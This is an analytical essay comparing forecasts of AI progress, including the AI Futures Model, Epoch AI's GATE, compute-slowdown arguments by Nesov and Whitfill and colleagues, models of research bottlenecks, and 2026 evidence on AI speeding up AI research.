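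The AI Futures Model, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, simulates the leading AI company instead of the whole economy. The forecaster enters the company's compute and staff for each year in advance, and the model calculates how fast these improve the company's algorithms and how much AI speeds up the work. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

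| Model | How spending enters | Ceilings | If spending slows | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | a separate trend | each trend levels off | chips and algorithms keep improving as before | AGI in 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | buys compute and research | chip efficiency, and algorithms about 10¹² times better | chips and algorithms slow down too | AGI in 2040 |
| *GATE* | the planner chooses it | cost of computation, algorithms and total compute | this happens only when AI pays less than other uses | AGI in 2034 |
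| AI Futures Model | a fixed series for the leading company | limits of intelligence | training runs and experiments grow more slowly | Automated Coder around 2028 |

The date in the last row is Daniel Kokotajlo's. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group said in August that its timelines had shortened slightly since then. The group's other forecasters use their own parameters.

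The August update by AI Futures Project also gives a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The calculation doesn't include compute, and it assumes that whatever has driven the trend, including budgets, will continue for another two years.

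The full model includes compute, but AI Futures Project has not updated its compute series since December 2025, and one of its forecasters now expects more investment than the series implies. When the group replaced its earlier model, assuming slower growth in compute and staff delayed its median forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year, and counting experimental compute as an input to research delayed it by about another year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* also assumes that data improve in step with algorithms, though one forecaster lengthens the resulting timeline to allow for a data shortage.

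### What does it cost to build quickly?

Of the four models, *GATE* has the most explicit account of why money cannot buy unlimited compute at once. It adds an adjustment cost that rises steeply with the speed of building. Let x be the compute that the world adds in a year, as a multiple of what it already has. Let y be the spending required, as a multiple of what all the existing compute would cost at ordinary prices. With the model's default values,

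y = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8

| Compute added in a year | Spending required (y) | Average price, compared with ordinary prices |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 | 10 times |
| 200% | 78 | 39 times |

These defaults look too pessimistic. The world's AI computing capacity has been more than doubling each year, so by this formula buyers should be paying over ten times the ordinary price. Prices for some memory chips rose only part of the way to that level, and rents for H100s rose far less. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 4 by judgement, because it thought chip factories are harder to expand than ordinary ones. With both parameters at the mild end of its ranges, doubling the stock in a year raises the price to only 2.3 times the ordinary level.

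The model also has three ceilings. A dollar of hardware can perform at most 10²³ FLOP a year, 100,000 times as much as at the start of 2025. Algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient according to the paper's parameter table, or 100,000 times according to the text beside it. Total compute cannot exceed 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, the amount that ideal silicon chips could perform with 1 per cent of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

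The ceilings slow progress long before they are reached. When hardware is halfway to its ceiling on a logarithmic scale, research improves it half as fast as it would without a ceiling. If research raised algorithmic efficiency by 70 per cent a year, compounded continuously, with no ceiling, efficiency would rise about 1,100-fold in ten years. The same research would raise it 190-fold with a ceiling of 100,000 and 135-fold with a ceiling of 10,000. Over a decade, the discrepancy between the table and the text therefore matters less than the decision to include a ceiling.

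The hardware ceiling seems too high. Epoch AI derives it from the efficiency limit for 4-bit arithmetic, 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, although the starting value counts 16-bit operations. Using the paper's 16-bit limit of 3 × 10¹⁴ would lower the ceiling to about 10²² FLOP a year per dollar. Even that figure assumes electricity will cost a tenth of today's price. The stated range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵ easily covers the difference.

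*GATE* also assumes that research money has a smaller effect than one might expect from the history of chips. It uses an estimate that doubling the effective number of hardware researchers eventually brings 5.2 doublings of efficiency, close to the figure from Bloom and colleagues. But it assumes that a 10 per cent larger budget increases effective research labour by only about 3.5 per cent. As a result, doubling the hardware budget brings 1.8 doublings of efficiency, and doubling the software budget makes algorithms only about 35 per cent more efficient.

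### If compute slows, does AI slow as much?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's forecast, limits on compute slow this growth somewhat, but extra investment in algorithms partly offsets the slowdown.

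Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker connect the two much more tightly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their argument has four steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective training compute.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, by the same equation that Bloom and colleagues used for chips, but with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.
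3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's compute, then

   growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

   where ε is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent.
4. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been steady too. If it stays steady, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

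The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these figures, ten times as much compute raises time horizon nearly eightfold. Larger training runs multiply it by about 2.8, and the better algorithms that more experiments produce multiply it by a further 2.7.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projections, reported in September 2025, in which its compute grows at nearly the old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

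A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the doublings needed to reach them come after it begins. If the growth rate of compute halves in two years, each doubling of time horizon might then take 14 months instead of seven. In that case, a milestone three doublings beyond that point would arrive 21 months late, and one ten doublings beyond it almost six years late. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is shorter than its 50 per cent one, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length and would be delayed more.

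The fourth step is the weak point, because two quantities that both grow steadily for six years will look proportional whatever the cause. Nagy and colleagues had the same problem with experience curves. The paper partly checks this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, but showed signs of levelling off among the largest models. If the levelling is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

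The second step rules out a software-only takeoff. Its equation includes experimental compute but leaves out researchers' labour, so a million AI researchers working on a fixed supply of chips would add nothing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and add labour to the equation in an appendix. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute still cuts the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent.

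That result depends on labour growing at a human pace. If AI agents instead made effective research labour grow tenfold a year, while compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold, time horizon would grow about 12 per cent faster than before, by the appendix's formula and figures. The link between compute and progress would hold through an ordinary hiring boom but might not if research were automated.

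### Predictions of a slowdown

In January 2022 CSET argued that growth in training compute would have to slow within two or three years, and might already have done so. The compute used to train the largest models had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. At a constant price of compute, a training run on that trend would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027.

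The trend did break. Extrapolating it gives a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021, but GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵. When Grok 4 appeared in 2025, the extrapolation was about 900 times too high.

CSET was less successful in predicting what would come next. It expected progress to rely more on algorithms and applications than on more compute, but the old, unsustainable trend in training compute gave way to another very fast one, with growth of four- to fivefold a year. To show how extreme the old trend was, CSET pointed to the Apollo programme, whose yearly cost would be about $450 billion today. Five technology companies invested more than that in the first nine months of 2026, though the money went to all their data centres and other projects, not to one model.

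Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar argument with newer figures. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. That is a 160-fold increase in computing speed in four years, or about 3.55-fold a year. Spending on the largest systems had been growing 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 one impossible unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stopped rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper.

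The 2028 system would have the capacity of about 15 million H100s. Even Meta's Hyperion site should have only about a quarter of that in January 2028, so a developer would have to connect several sites or fall behind Nesov's schedule. The slowdown could therefore begin a little earlier than the title suggests.

Commenters on the essay questioned how severe the slowdown would be. One calculated from the supply side that chip production might grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22. Falling profit margins on chips could also shorten that time, but Nesov replied that eliminating margins entirely would save less than three years. Another commenter expected AI progress to lag behind compute, so that a slowdown in 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

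Nesov's projection looks optimistic in its later years because of physical limits. It assumes that computation per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year until 2050, or about 2,000-fold in total. That is more than silicon seems able to provide at today's electricity prices, so the later years would require cheaper electricity or a different technology.

The AI Futures Model assumes a much milder slowdown. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) approximates the model's compute series after 2030 with growth that falls gradually from twofold a year to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. Compute would then grow about 500-fold during the 2030s, against 29-fold at Nesov's rate. If computation per dollar keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the leading company would have to increase its spending 18-fold to make up the difference. An economy that AI had already transformed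 might pay for that, but this is a large assumption to leave in an input series.

The difference between the two budget paths has little effect on the headline dates, because most of the milestones arrive before the paths have separated far. Forecasters who expect automated research by 2030 can almost ignore budgets in 2035, but the budget is one of the most important inputs for those who expect it in 2040.

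### Buying researchers with compute

A company that wants more human researchers has to find, hire and train them, which is partly why *GATE* assumes that research labour rises much less than research budgets. If AI could do the same work, the company would need only more compute to run it, and its spending on equipment and on research would largely merge.

If every extra dollar in that model bought a full dollar's worth of research labour, doubling the software research budget would eventually make algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient, instead of 1.35 times. This works only if compute is for sale, so a shortage of chips would also cause a shortage of researchers.

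Research could also speed up without any extra money. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency A, and the equation from chip research becomes

growth of A = α A^λ A^(−β) = α A^(λ−β)

If the ratio λ/β is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows down.

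Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The estimate behind Epoch AI's model is 1.25. The OpenAI figure of 0.95 covers labour and experiments together. If only labour grows, labour's share of 0.67 reduces it to 0.64. The plausible range includes values above and below 1, so the equation alone cannot show whether software could take off without more chips.

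Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that acceleration is more likely than not and could produce dramatically better AI within months. It names two obstacles: the time needed to train each new generation of AI and the fixed supply of compute for experiments.

### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The shortage of experiments is the main argument against a rapid software takeoff. If every idea needs a test and the chips are busy, more researchers mostly lengthen the queue. Economists describe this with a production function in which L is research labour, E is experimental compute and, with equal weights,

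research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is one half, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 / (1/L + 1/E). If L and E are both 1, output is 1. If labour, L, then grows without limit while E stays at 1, 1/L approaches zero and research output approaches 2, only double its starting level.

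| Research labour multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.87 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 13 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | about 100 | unlimited |

The middle value of σ is close to the median in the AI Futures Model, though that model doesn't use equal weights. METR's simpler model uses σ = 1, which allows unlimited labour to produce unlimited progress. Its author, Thomas Kwa, replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters, and that the choice of σ makes little difference over that range. The table mostly supports this for values between 0.87 and 1, but not for 0.5.

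Even in Kwa's model, most of the growth in research output comes from compute. The model assumes that people concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do, so automating 99 per cent of tasks makes human labour 100 times as effective. But research output rises only as a small power of labour. With an exponent of 0.2, which is within the model's range, 99 per cent automation raises output 2.5-fold. Compute grows about 140-fold between 2026 and early 2032, which raises output about 30-fold if the exponent for compute is 0.7. A forecast of rapid automation can therefore depend heavily on continued spending on chips.

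Better judgement could help overcome a shortage of compute. The AI Futures Model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. In the model, an AI with twice the taste gets twice as much from each chip, however scarce chips are. In 38 per cent of the simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update*, improving taste alone made each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. AI researchers could also choose problems that need less compute. A formula fitted to how people do research today leaves out both possibilities.

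### The evidence from autumn 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the strongest evidence of a speed-up so far. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR separated AI's help from the effect of more compute.

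Google DeepMind reported the opposite about itself in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have meant something broader than the October report measured, or the situation may have changed, but the report has the advantage of giving figures.

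In *TasteVal* (2026), one of two direct tests of research skill, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months. Such skill would ease the experimental bottleneck because it saves chips as well as labour.

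Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. AI seems good at searching efficiently once somebody has set the problem, but much less reliable at finding a new approach.

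A doubling of speed at Anthropic fits almost any view of bottlenecks, because even σ = 0.5 allows it. A fivefold speed-up would be hard to explain with a σ that low, unless compute rose to match or taste improved greatly. If AI labour kept multiplying but progress stayed at twice the old rate, this would support the view that experiments are the limit.

### Software, chip design and chip production

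Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that AI could also improve chip designs and build more chip factories. They argue that each of these feedback loops could speed up AI progress, and that together they could raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

How far each loop can go is very uncertain. For software, Forethought estimates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of progress beyond the first AI that fully automates AI research, compared with four or five in Epoch AI's model. Chip design might improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's bound, but by only a little over two with conventional silicon. How far chip production can grow depends on energy. AI data centres were using about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply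 about 50,000 times as much, or nearly five orders of magnitude more.

The loops also run at different speeds. Better software works on every installed chip, while a better chip design helps only as factories make new chips. More production needs new factories, so if budgets stopped growing, the production loop would stall first, while software could still improve. The AI Futures Model leaves out automated chip research and production. One of its forecasters thinks that, with these included, AI would be quite unlikely to take five years or more to go from automating coding to matching top experts in nearly everything.

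### What do AI researchers think drives progress?

Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers about five causes of recent progress: researchers' effort, cheaper computation, training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents estimated how much slower progress would have been if the past decade had brought only half as much of one of these. They thought that halving any of the five would have slowed progress substantially.

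The answers are evidence that researchers don't think any single input explains all progress, but the answers don't isolate the effect of money. Funding pays for researchers, data and chips, so halving it would also have reduced those. Respondents were also judging a decade when budgets were small by today's standards, so half the funding would have been easier to replace than half of $500 billion would be.

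Surveys are less useful for predicting dates. In the same survey, the median year by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for automating every occupation was 2116. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* takes this gap as a sign that most experts have not thought deeply about such forecasts. A researcher may know which resource is limiting next month's experiment but have little idea what a trillion dollars could do in ten years.
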